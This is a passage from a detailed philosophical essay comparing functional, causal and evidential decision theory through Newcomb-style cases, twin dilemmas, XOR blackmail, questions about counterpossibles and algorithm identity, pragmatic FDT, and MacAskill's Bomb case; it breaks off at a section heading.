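Updating is a safe shortcut here because the chance of a dark sky doesn't depend on the hermit's policy, and what happens on dark evenings doesn't depend on what he would do on clear ones. The first condition fails in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Vaniver, a MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describes a bet in which only the second fails. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she wins, he owes her $2, and if she loses, she owes him $1. He pays only if he predicts that she would pay if she lost. Her policy can't affect the coin, but a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, while refusing is worth nothing. An agent who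 updates on having lost sees no reason to hand over the dollar, so she doesn't get paid when she wins.

Both conditions hold in MacAskill's sandwich case. Suppose that before the tasting the man thought it 70% likely that he would prefer avocado to hummus, and that a sandwich is worth $10 to him if it has his preferred filling and $6 otherwise. By those earlier probabilities, always ordering avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $6 = $8.80. Ordering whichever filling he turns out to prefer is worth $10, which supports Demski's reply.

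MacAskill also thought, from reading Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, that FDT would recommend avocado, but even the published version that compares acts would not. In that version, the agent intervenes on his output for the observation he has made, which is that hummus tastes better. Changing that output to "avocado" makes him worse off when he makes this observation and changes nothing in other cases. MacAskill is right, however, that Yudkowsky and Soares never say that FDT calculates expected utility with the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. Demski attributes this omission to the paper's focus on puzzles about logic, for which it is unclear what those probabilities should be.

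### Twins, voters and later selves

FDT and CDT can give different advice even when nobody predicts what the agent will do. The clearest example is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They know they reason the same way, but neither can influence the other.

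Whatever her twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, so a CDT agent defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent treats both decisions as outputs of one function. She cooperates because she gets $1,000,000 if the function outputs "cooperate" and only $1,000 if it outputs "defect". The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, and a comparison of the payoffs supports him. If the twins' shared way of reasoning makes their choices match with probability r, cooperating is better whenever r is above 0.5005, which is also the threshold for one-boxing.

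*FDT only applies to embedded agents* describes FDT as a theory for an agent who rationally believes that another agent is very likely to predict her actions correctly. Its author accepted a reader's correction that the predictions needn't be so accurate. The twin dilemma shows that FDT can apply without any predictions, since neither twin acts on a forecast. Each twin's decision could loosely be called a prediction of the other's, because it would be an excellent guide to it.

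Real twins would never be in exactly the same situation. One might be in a red room and the other in a blue one, so their functions would have different inputs. A reader of *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* shows how an FDT agent could deal with this difference. The agent supposes that FDT cooperates in her situation and considers the steps of the calculation that led to that choice. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, every step is still valid, so FDT cooperates in her twin's situation too. By the same argument, if it defects in hers, it defects in her twin's. This works because the colour doesn't affect the decision. Such an argument is much harder to construct for two people who merely think alike.

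Schwarz defends the causal verdict. In his version, Twinky and her clone each get a year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing shortens Twinky's sentence whatever the clone does, so he considers it rational, and he concludes that irrational people sometimes do better. He would rather change what Twinky wants than change the decision theory. Suppose she minded her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stayed silent, she would count two years for silence and ten for confessing. If the clone confessed, she would count ten either way. She could then stay silent on causal grounds. This may well be how decent people escape such dilemmas, but it doesn't answer the original question about twins who care only about themselves.

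Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an election in which an agent must spend $1,000 to reach the voting booth and gets $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. They say that CDT agents would each stay home unless already convinced that the others would vote. FDT agents who know that they all reason alike would vote, since each compares gaining $999,000 if they all vote with gaining nothing if none do.

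This is a weaker criticism of CDT than the twin dilemma, because CDT agents may vote or stay home here depending on what they expect, whereas in the twin dilemma they defect whatever they expect. A CDT agent gains by voting if there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine will all vote. If she thinks they decide independently, a 47% chance of each one voting is enough. CDT agents who all expect each other to vote will therefore keep voting. FDT's advantage here is that its followers don't need a lucky set of expectations to begin with.

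In another of their examples, the agent has to coordinate only with her future self. Getting fit would take her a few dozen visits to the gym. She values being fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a visit at $1,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for her going in future. An FDT agent notices that she will face much the same decision next week. Unless something relevant changes in between, she should assume that she will keep making whichever choice she makes today. If getting fit takes forty visits, she is comparing $1,000,000 for always going with $40,000 for always skipping, so she goes.

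A CDT agent may not always skip. Suppose there are only forty sessions and she must attend them all to get fit. If she has been to thirty-nine, the last one will make her fit, so she goes. At the thirty-ninth session she can foresee this, so she goes then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier session. But if there is no deadline, she can skip today because she expects to start tomorrow, then skip tomorrow for the same reason.

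FDT helps with that kind of procrastination, but only if today's decision and tomorrow's count as the same one. Strictly speaking, they have different inputs, since the date will have changed and she may be more tired. The argument therefore depends mostly on the proviso that nothing relevant changes. A hermit could face this problem too, so FDT and CDT may disagree even in a life without predictors or twins.

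### A predictor who makes no difference

FDT and CDT can also agree when there is a predictor. Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised an example called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she got a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and would pay, or she has termites and wouldn't pay. Suppose he never errs and she has just received the letter, which explains all this.

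An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying would prove that she has no termites and refusing would prove that she has them. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. A CDT agent refuses, because she reasons that her house is either infested or not, and that paying would only make her $1,000 poorer.

An FDT agent compares her two possible outputs on receiving the letter. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

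| Output on receiving the letter | Termites (probability t) | No termites (probability 1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives; loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter arrives; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Refusing saves her $1,000 if she has no termites and makes no difference if she has them, so in expectation it saves (1 − t) × $1,000. If t is 10%, this comes to $900, so she refuses as well.

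*Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation, in which an FDT agent who would pay loses $1,001,000 if there are termites. But if the predictor is never wrong, an agent who would pay gets no letter when her house is infested, so she can't lose the extra $1,000. Refusing is still never worse than paying, and sometimes better.

Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent have each refused to pay and found termites. Asked what would have happened if she had paid, the CDT agent says that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and $1,000 less, which implies that an unerring predictor would have erred. The FDT agent says that the letter wouldn't have come. Both refuse despite this disagreement, because the agent's decision function affects only whether the letter arrives, and its arrival in itself makes her no worse off. A prediction can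 make FDT and CDT diverge only if something the agent values depends on it, as the million dollars does in Newcomb's problem.

### Correlations that an FDT agent ignores

In the smoking lesion problem, a variant of the earlier chewing-gum case, nobody predicts or copies the agent. Smoking is correlated with a fatal cancer because a lesion tends to cause both. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains, while CDT and FDT agents smoke.

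Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation for FDT is more awkward than the story suggests, because they assume that the agent can't tell whether she enjoys smoking. In their version, she enjoys it if she has the lesion and slightly dislikes it otherwise, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions she is computing. If p is her probability of having the lesion, the function that goes with enjoying cigarettes controls her act with probability p. Changing that function's output from "refrain" to "smoke" doesn't change her risk of cancer and adds p × $1,000 to her expected utility.

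They then call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. One reason is that people usually know whether they want a cigarette. The other is that an EDT agent in this problem has false beliefs. If she lived among EDT agents, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the statistics to be accurate, she would have to be living, without realising it, among people who decide differently from her. The case illustrates the difference between correlation and dependence, but it is poor evidence against EDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses XOR blackmail instead, where the agent knows her own desires.

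EDT can also go wrong in a simpler setting. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a medical check-up that costs $1,000. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 will infer that if she takes the $100, a ray has probably struck her and she will lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100.

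FDT and CDT may disagree even when a correlation doesn't reflect dependence on the agent's function. A possible example is Murder Lesion, a case from the philosopher James Joyce. A woman is aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him would make her country 10 units better off, shooting and missing would make it 30 units worse off, and not shooting would change nothing. A fifth of the population has a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those who have it, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, only 10% can, and they always hit.

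If she puts her chance of having the lesion at 20%, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she should shoot. But feeling inclined to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion. On Joyce's version of CDT, she keeps revising her estimate as her inclinations change, until she puts the chance at 25%, at which point shooting is worth 0 and she is indifferent.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that an FDT agent should shoot, at least in one version of the story, but grants that the right answer could differ in others. Levinstein and Soares argue that a lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, although it can change whether someone acts on that output. They suppose that some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends. In the remaining cases, the output "shoot" is worth 2 units on average, so the agent should shoot. They accept that people who shoot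 may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors that no advice could change.

An agent who reasons in this way has to know which correlations to ignore. The Substack version of the LessWrong critique makes this harder by adding an algorithm to the smoking case. The algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion, and if she does, it damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. If an FDT agent took into account everything she would expect other algorithms to do given her own output, she would abstain, just as an EDT agent would. To justify smoking, she has to say that this algorithm responds to her lesion and not to her decision function. That seems right, but she has to rely on her own understanding of the story, because FDT has no rule for deciding which arrows belong in the graph.

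## Which correlations count as dependence on the decision function

An FDT agent who leaves arrows out of her graph ends up reasoning like a follower of CDT, and one who draws an arrow for every correlation ends up reasoning like a follower of EDT. FDT's recommendations are distinctive only when something she values depends on her decision function other than through her act. The clearest examples are in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where several people or machines implement the same function. Most real predictors instead make a reasonable guess from a handful of facts about a person, and it is hard to say whether such a guess depends on her decision function or merely correlates with it.

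### Predictors who don't model the agent

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a predictor can forecast an agent's choice without modelling her. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor can base the forecast on where she comes from. The predictor might also know how she has acted in the past, or have painted the $1,000 box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these methods involves anything like running her algorithm. A forecast only has to be somewhat better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill thinks that most possible Newcomb problems are of this sort. He expects an FDT agent to treat these forecasts as mere correlations and take both boxes. He objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

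Some defenders of FDT accept the two-boxing. Vaniver comments that a predictor uses either features the agent can control by deciding or features she can't, such as being Scottish. In the second case she can't affect what is in the closed box, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. Another reader suggests asking how easily she could make the predictor wrong. If a Scot takes both boxes, a predictor who goes by nationality will still have expected her to take one, whereas a predictor who simulated her would have expected her to take both. Demski adds that some problems may be Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT, although he shares the feeling that theories in this family two-box more often than they should.

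Two-boxing against the nationality predictor fits Yudkowsky and Soares's aim of treating predictors differently from lesions, since a birthplace is more like a lesion. But Newcomb's problem is usually stated with only the predictor's track record, and an FDT agent also needs to know his method, which she can't infer from a good record. Yudkowsky and Soares specify the method by assuming that the predictor builds an accurate representation of the agent.

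Nationality may also be more relevant than it looks. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots, including the agent, read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale is connected with why she takes both boxes. If she supposes that her reasoning leads to one box instead, she should probably suppose that the other readers take one box too. Suppose the predictor fills the box for any Scot if more than half of all Scots one-box. If 45% already do, another 10% would reverse the forecast, but if 30% or 70% do, it would make no difference. An agent who doesn't know the figure has to compare a certain $1,000 with some chance of changing the forecast and gaining $1,000,000. One-boxing is better if she puts that chance above one in a thousand.

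Past behaviour differs from nationality, although MacAskill groups them together. If the agent has faced the same boxes before and the predictor has a record of her choices, she made those choices with the decision function she is using now. As with the weekly decision about going to the gym, she should suppose that her earlier choices, and any forecast based on them, would have been different if her function's output were different. This argument doesn't apply if the predictor only knows that she buys lottery tickets, because buying a ticket is her function's output in another situation.

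In *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses an example about a gene to show why statistics can't define the kind of dependence FDT needs. Some people are born with a gene that correlates strongly with two-boxing, and the predictor looks only at whether the agent has it. The agent's choice doesn't affect her genes, so FDT is supposed to tell her to take both boxes. But suppose she judges what depends on her algorithm by asking how much money she would expect if she learned that it was disposed to one-box. She would expect to lack the gene and find the closed box full, so she would take one box. Bentham's Bulldog observes that this method turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT.

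As in the smoking lesion problem, the statistics must come from people who decide differently from the agent, which makes the example somewhat artificial. But she still needs a way to tell that the gene doesn't depend on her decision function.

It seems that an agent using functional decision theory can't measure dependence by how well two outputs correlate, because then a gene that correlates with its choice would count as depending on its decision function. If the agent requires an exact copy of its algorithm, hardly any predictor will count. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is a principled standard in between. Such a standard can't rest on irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes, and he sees no fact about whether changing his own algorithm would change his brother's, though one could at least estimate the correlation between them.

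### How much dependence is enough

The agent may not know what kind of predictor she faces. Suppose she thinks the forecast depends on her decision function with probability q, and that if it does, it is right with probability r. If it doesn't, the closed box has the same chance of being full whatever she decides. Let M be the prize the closed box may hold and T the sum in the open box.

If the dependence is real, one-boxing is better by (2r − 1) × M − T. If it isn't, one-boxing loses her T. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, she should take one box if

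q × (2r − 1) × M > T.

When she is certain of the dependence, the usual calculation gives the threshold of 50.05% accuracy. When she is uncertain about it but would expect 99% accuracy if it were real, the condition becomes q × 0.98 × $1,000,000 > $1,000, so q, her probability that the dependence is real, only has to exceed about 0.1%. The threshold is much higher in Bentham's Bulldog's version of Newcomb's problem, where the larger prize is only $2,000.

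| Accuracy if the dependence is real | Lowest q for one-boxing, $1,000,000 prize | Lowest q for one-boxing, $2,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10% | 51% |
| 80% | 0.17% | 83% |
| 60% | 0.50% | Two-boxing is always better |

An FDT agent who is 99% sure that the predictor bases its prediction only on nationality should therefore still take one box when the prize is $1,000,000, because her expected gain is 0.01 × $980,000 − $1,000 = $8,800. MacAskill's claim that FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems holds only if the agent is nearly certain how the predictor works, or if the prize isn't much larger than the sum in the open box.

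Almost any doubt therefore leads to the same choice, so the boundary of dependence matters less in the famous version of the problem than the dispute suggests. It is a little uncomfortable that an agent who thinks there is one chance in five hundred that her decision matters to the forecast will leave $1,000 behind because of it. But this discomfort isn't peculiar to FDT, since anyone who maximises expected value has to take small chances of large prizes seriously.

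### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where the world has none. In his example, a physical process tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in the closed box. No one is making a prediction, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. If instead a person looks at the process, works out whether it will make the agent one-box, and fills the box if so, MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend one-boxing. He finds it arbitrary that adding a person to the chain should matter so much.

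Vaniver denies that the advice depends on whether somebody makes a prediction. In the graph he would draw, the process still comes before the agent's decision, and the person who reads it is only another link between the process and the money. The agent therefore takes both boxes either way, just as she does when the predictor reads her genes.

MacAskill's other argument for this point is harder to answer. Suppose we gradually make the process more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor with a model of the person choosing. At some step FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. Several readers reply that rational choices often switch abruptly. If one of two hotels slowly raises its price, at some point a traveller should book the other. Demski observes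 that CDT has such points too. If a coin toss determines which of two causal structures an agent is in, a slight change to the coin's bias can change what she should do according to CDT.

But a traveller at the switching point hardly cares which hotel she books. If dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change could take an FDT agent from losing $1,000 by one-boxing to gaining $979,000 by it. This jump in value is odd, and it doesn't occur in the hotel case.

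Uncertainty removes the jump in many cases. With the usual sums and 99% accuracy, the advantage of one-boxing is $980,000 × q − $1,000, where q is the agent's probability that the forecast depends on her function. As q increases, the advantage rises smoothly from −$1,000 to $979,000. She switches to one-boxing when it passes zero, where she is indifferent, like the traveller. One of the readers who replied to MacAskill makes the same argument about an agent who isn't sure whether she faces Newcomb's problem or something like a lesion case.

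This works well if she doesn't know whether the predictor simulates her or looks up her birthplace, but less well if she knows every physical detail of the process and still wonders whether it counts as computing her function. Her uncertainty would then be about a further fact, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. A defender could say instead that dependence comes in degrees, since an imperfect model weakens it. Each small change to the process might then slightly alter how reliably its result would follow the agent's, so FDT would have no sudden jump even for an agent who knew everything. But the defender would need a measure of this reliability that differs from ordinary correlation, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer one.

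Bentham's Bulldog also objects that an FDT agent may respond differently to two predictors whose forecasts are perfectly correlated. But CDT agents also treat correlated things differently. Even if a barometer always falls before a storm, a CDT agent who wants good weather won't hold up the needle to get it. If the objection works against FDT, it works against any theory that distinguishes correlation from influence.

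### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

MacAskill's third objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a machine is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. But if the minus sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. The machines' internal workings don't determine which interpretation is correct. MacAskill concludes that even when a predictor simulates an agent, whether the predictor is running her algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, so what FDT recommends is indeterminate.

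The calculator example is not much of a problem for functional decision theory. One of MacAskill's readers compares the calculators to a simulation that reports its choices in French. If the agent's output is "two boxes" whenever the simulation's is "deux boîtes", she can compare both taking one box with both taking two, without deciding whether the two algorithms are identical. Someone who sees one calculator's display can likewise work out what the other will show, whatever the minus sign means in another country. A reader of the Bentham's Bulldog post suggests that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation could in principle settle whether two algorithms are identical, and would count the calculators as one algorithm with different labels.

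MacAskill also worries that, on a generous account of what it takes to run an algorithm, too many systems will count as running the same one. On most accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's steps. There are usually many such mappings, so a single system may be running many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision function under one of these mappings, she would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined choosing differently, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to which box she should take.

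Demski agrees that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account, and thinks a successful one would have to exclude such matches. He adds that he needs an account of computation anyway, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes. That gives him a reason to look for an account, but it doesn't show that one exists.

It would help if the agent counted only matches that she could use to predict what a system will do. After watching almost any two complicated systems run, somebody could find a way to pair up their states, but the pairing wouldn't help anyone predict what either would do next. The rule "change the sign" also works for sums that nobody has entered yet, so the foreign calculator's match would count as dependence. The economy's would not, unless someone discovered a surprising law of economics. However, this restriction makes dependence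 partly a matter of what people can predict, and no longer purely a matter of logic.

### Supposing that a function had another output

Even if everyone agreed on which systems compute the agent's function, she would still have to imagine it giving a different output for the same input, which no function can do. If FDT yields one-boxing for a given input, it does so necessarily, so to evaluate two-boxing the agent must consider a counterpossible, a supposition that could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

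It is hard to know what to imagine when supposing that a mathematical fact is false. MacAskill tries to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he pictures a world without atoms or electrons, in which nothing has value. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, lists some less drastic readings. Addition could have an exception for these two numbers, the plus sign could stand for another operation, or the numerals to the right of the equals sign could be in base 16. The same choice arises when an agent imagines FDT recommending two boxes. She might imagine a different procedure, the usual procedure with an exception for this one input, or another theory called FDT.

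One of Schwarz's three more specific worries comes from the way mathematicians prove that something is impossible. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such arguments, whatever follows from the supposition would be true if the supposition were true, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing leads to a contradiction, so it follows that the closed box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

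Schwarz also worries that supposing a different output for her function can make an agent's probabilities incoherent. Under that supposition she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which can entail that the function doesn't have that output. She would then be certain of some premises and of the denial of something they entail, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference and belief, applies to FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes probabilities that stay coherent under a supposition.

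He also points out that people mostly know how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But what FDT recommends isn't confined to any time or place. When the agent imagines her decision function giving a different output for the problem in front of her, it is unclear whether she may keep its outputs for other problems fixed. If she may not, FDT will sometimes favour an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem, which is the difficulty raised by the predictor who knows only that she buys lottery tickets.

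Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about whether an unproved conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, since she only needs to know how things like a prediction of her act would change. People seem to manage this reasonably well. They notice when others are predicting them and think about how their choices bear on those predictions.

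The comparison with mathematicians is partly fair. While the agent is deliberating, she doesn't know what her function will output, just as a mathematician doesn't know whether an unproved conjecture is true. Demski mentions logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. But he says researchers have so far used it only to work out what an agent should expect on learning that a claim is true. That is an evidential kind of supposition, and under it the gene would again count as depending on the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some functional decision theorists hope for a version of the theory based on conditioning, so not all of them would object to this result.

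*Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests, more speculatively, that if everything is provable on the supposition that FDT recommends an act it doesn't actually recommend, one could detect the contaminated worlds by checking whether 0 = 1 is provable in them, and discard them. Only the act that FDT really recommends would remain. The essay's author thinks this probably won't work, and there is a reason to agree. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the test would discard one-boxing instead. The test might therefore reveal what FDT recommends, but it couldn't explain why that act is better, which is what the agent was comparing the acts to find out. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT against Bentham's Bulldog, leaves this part of the objection for others to answer.

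Defenders of FDT often respond that CDT needs impossible suppositions too, though CDT's seem easier to work with. In a deterministic world, a physical agent can take only one act, so a CDT agent who compares two acts also imagines something that couldn't happen. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the agent can imagine the world's initial conditions were slightly different. Demski made a stronger argument, that physics is ultimately mathematics and so suppositions about physical events are mathematical as well. Another reader objected that one can suppose a physical system to be in a different state and work out what happens next, which is well defined even if it violates a physical law. Demski later said that he no longer endorsed the argument.

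### Agents who don't know their own algorithm

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the problem rarely arises for humans and can be solved when it does. He is a causal decision theorist, but he grants FDT's verdicts in the standard cases for the sake of argument.

His first point concerns the phrase "my decision algorithm". Someone who says that the winning lottery number could have been higher means that a higher number could have won, not that the number that did win, say 7, could have been greater than it is. Similarly, an agent who supposes that her decision algorithm yields two-boxing may be supposing that she has a different algorithm, one that does yield two-boxing, which is not impossible. Schwarz had wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use a supposition of this sort, such as "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes here".

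The impossible supposition is needed only if the agent is certain which function she computes and would stay certain whatever output she imagined it giving. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. Most people don't meet it, because they can't observe how they make decisions. He allows some exceptions, such as a person who learns her algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more plausible exception, and Kocurek notes that FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start.

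Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar shortcut, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used some other function. They reply that she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function predicting as if that function behaved like the other one, so she gains nothing. Kocurek's reading seems to avoid this in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines whatever algorithm the agent has, because he would have examined a different algorithm if she had had one. It is less clear that his reading helps in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If an agent had a different algorithm, her twin in the next room would still have the old one, unless whatever made them alike had also been different. Likewise, if humans had built a calculator that computes something else, a calculator built by aliens at the other end of the universe would be unaffected. The possible supposition is easier to understand,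 but it may leave FDT unable to handle some of the cases that depend on logic alone.

For agents who do know their own algorithm, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities by distinguishing two uses of "not". An agent who supposes a contradiction, "A and not A", gives probability 1 under that supposition both to A and to what she calls "not A", although the two probabilities should add up to 1. But the rules of probability are stated in the theorist's language, where "not" needn't mean what it means within the agent's supposition. The rules still hold if "not A" in the theorist's sense has probability 0, even though "not A" in the agent's sense has probability 1.

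This also suggests how she might work out what follows from an impossible supposition. She looks for an interpretation of the terms that would make the supposition true, and asks what else would be true under it. People can do this with "6288 + 1048 is not 7336", for example, by imagining that the numerals are in a different base. Kocurek acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory, because a vast number of interpretations are possible and people consider only a few reasonable ones. He doubts that any one way of ranking them works everywhere, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones serve them best. His account makes it believable that an FDT agent can reason coherently about a different output, but she can't learn from it whether the person who knows her nationality would then have made a different forecast.

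### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, a defender of FDT responded to MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog with a version called pragmatic FDT, which gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. An agent treats another process as matching her own only if she can construct the match and test it. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends, and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
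2. She searches the world for processes that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each one, she looks for the way of deciding that would be best if the other process decided correspondingly. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT says.
4. If the best result beats the baseline, she decides in that way. If not, she does what CDT recommends.

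Two functions match when a consistent relabelling turns one into the other. If f is the agent's function, g the function that the other process computes, and φ a rule for translating her inputs and outputs into the other's, then f and g match when g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. One gets the other process's output by translating its input into the agent's terms, applying her function, and translating the result back. For the two calculators, φ leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of the answers. The match needn't cover everything the two systems do. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer, which would be enough if a low offer were the only thing at issue.

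An agent can use ordinary methods to find which systems depend on her decision function. Copies and faithful simulations are the easiest to recognise. Programs with different code may also perform the same task, as two sorting programs do. If a system's workings are hidden, she can test it by looking for an input on which it diverges from her own process. If she hears that somebody is a reliable predictor, she can investigate, with randomised trials if necessary, whether he tracks her decisions or some superficial correlate such as a gene. Nobody has proposed a usable match between a person's decisions and the US economy, so she can ignore that possibility until somebody does.

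The proposal's author accepts that FDT's recommendation will change as predictors improve, perhaps more than once. The agent finds no match with a predictor who goes by nationality, so she takes both boxes. If Scots realised this, they would all take both boxes after the predictor had expected them to take one. She usually takes both against a shrewd judge of character too, and he usually foresees it. The match with a predictor who simulates her is obvious, so she takes one. But if she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she should take one box there and both in reality.

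The verdict on the shrewd person doesn't follow from the procedure when the prize is a million dollars. The third step uses the same weighting as the calculation with q and r. If his judgement is right 60% of the time when it really tracks her decision, she should take one box as long as she thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that it does. The proposal's author says there is a real connection in this case, so the probability is presumably much higher. If the prize were only $2,000, two-boxing would be reasonable.

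The author admits that the procedure can fail. An agent may be unable to find a match that exists or to carry out the behaviour that would exploit it. If she assumed that she could always find one, she could contradict herself, for example when a match exists if and only if she can't find it. She will also do badly against a predictor who rewards her for choosing her second-best option instead of her best, because he responds to how she ranks the options and not just to what she chooses.

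Pragmatic FDT makes the theory easier to apply by considerably narrowing its scope. FDT's distinctive advice now covers only the cases in which the agent can find a dependence on her decision function, test it and gain by it, rather than every case in which such a dependence exists. Two agents who face the same predictor may therefore rightly choose differently because one is better at recognising copies of herself. Yudkowsky and Soares offered a single rule to replace CDT, but a pragmatic FDT agent still needs CDT whenever she finds no dependence she can use. Anyone who thinks CDT is mistaken about those decisions will think she is mistaken about them too.

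## The Bomb case and choice under certainty

A faithful simulation of an agent clearly depends on her decision function, though it can be hard to tell whether a rough forecast does. When a prediction comes from such a simulation, FDT gives definite advice. Its critics' favourite example is a case of this kind, and they find the advice absurd.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case called Bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent and that nobody has predicted any choice she will face later. She must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted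 she would take Right, and left it empty if he predicted Left. He makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note in which he said that he had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns. She reasons that if her decision function output "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, so the predictor would have put no bomb in the box and she would have saved $100.

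Because the agent is alone, refusing to pay cannot deter anyone from trying the same thing later, as it might in ordinary life. Any reason she has to take Left must come from a prediction that somebody made long ago.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent has no uncertainty about the state of the world or about how much utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks that nobody needs expected utility theory in such a situation, and that any plausible decision theory should respect the principle. The argument against FDT has four premises:

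1. Guaranteed Payoffs is true.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that taking Left would kill her and that taking Right would cost her $100.
3. Dying would be worse for her than losing $100.
4. FDT recommends Left.

If all four premises are true, FDT recommends the wrong choice. Nobody disputes that dying is worse than losing $100, but defenders of FDT have questioned each of the other three.

MacAskill anticipates the objection that Guaranteed Payoffs would never apply if, as many philosophers think, a rational person never gives a probability of 1 to a claim about the physical world. He replies that an agent may be certain of her own evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. The second reply is enough. If dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, and she considers only what will happen from now on, Right is better as long as she thinks there is more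 than one chance in ten thousand that taking Left will set off the bomb.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the objection more bluntly, saying that FDT tells people to set themselves on fire for no benefit. Some defenders have told him this is unfair, because the agent benefits from having a decision function with that output. He answers that when the agent acts, she knows that taking Left will bring no benefits.

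### When FDT recommends Left

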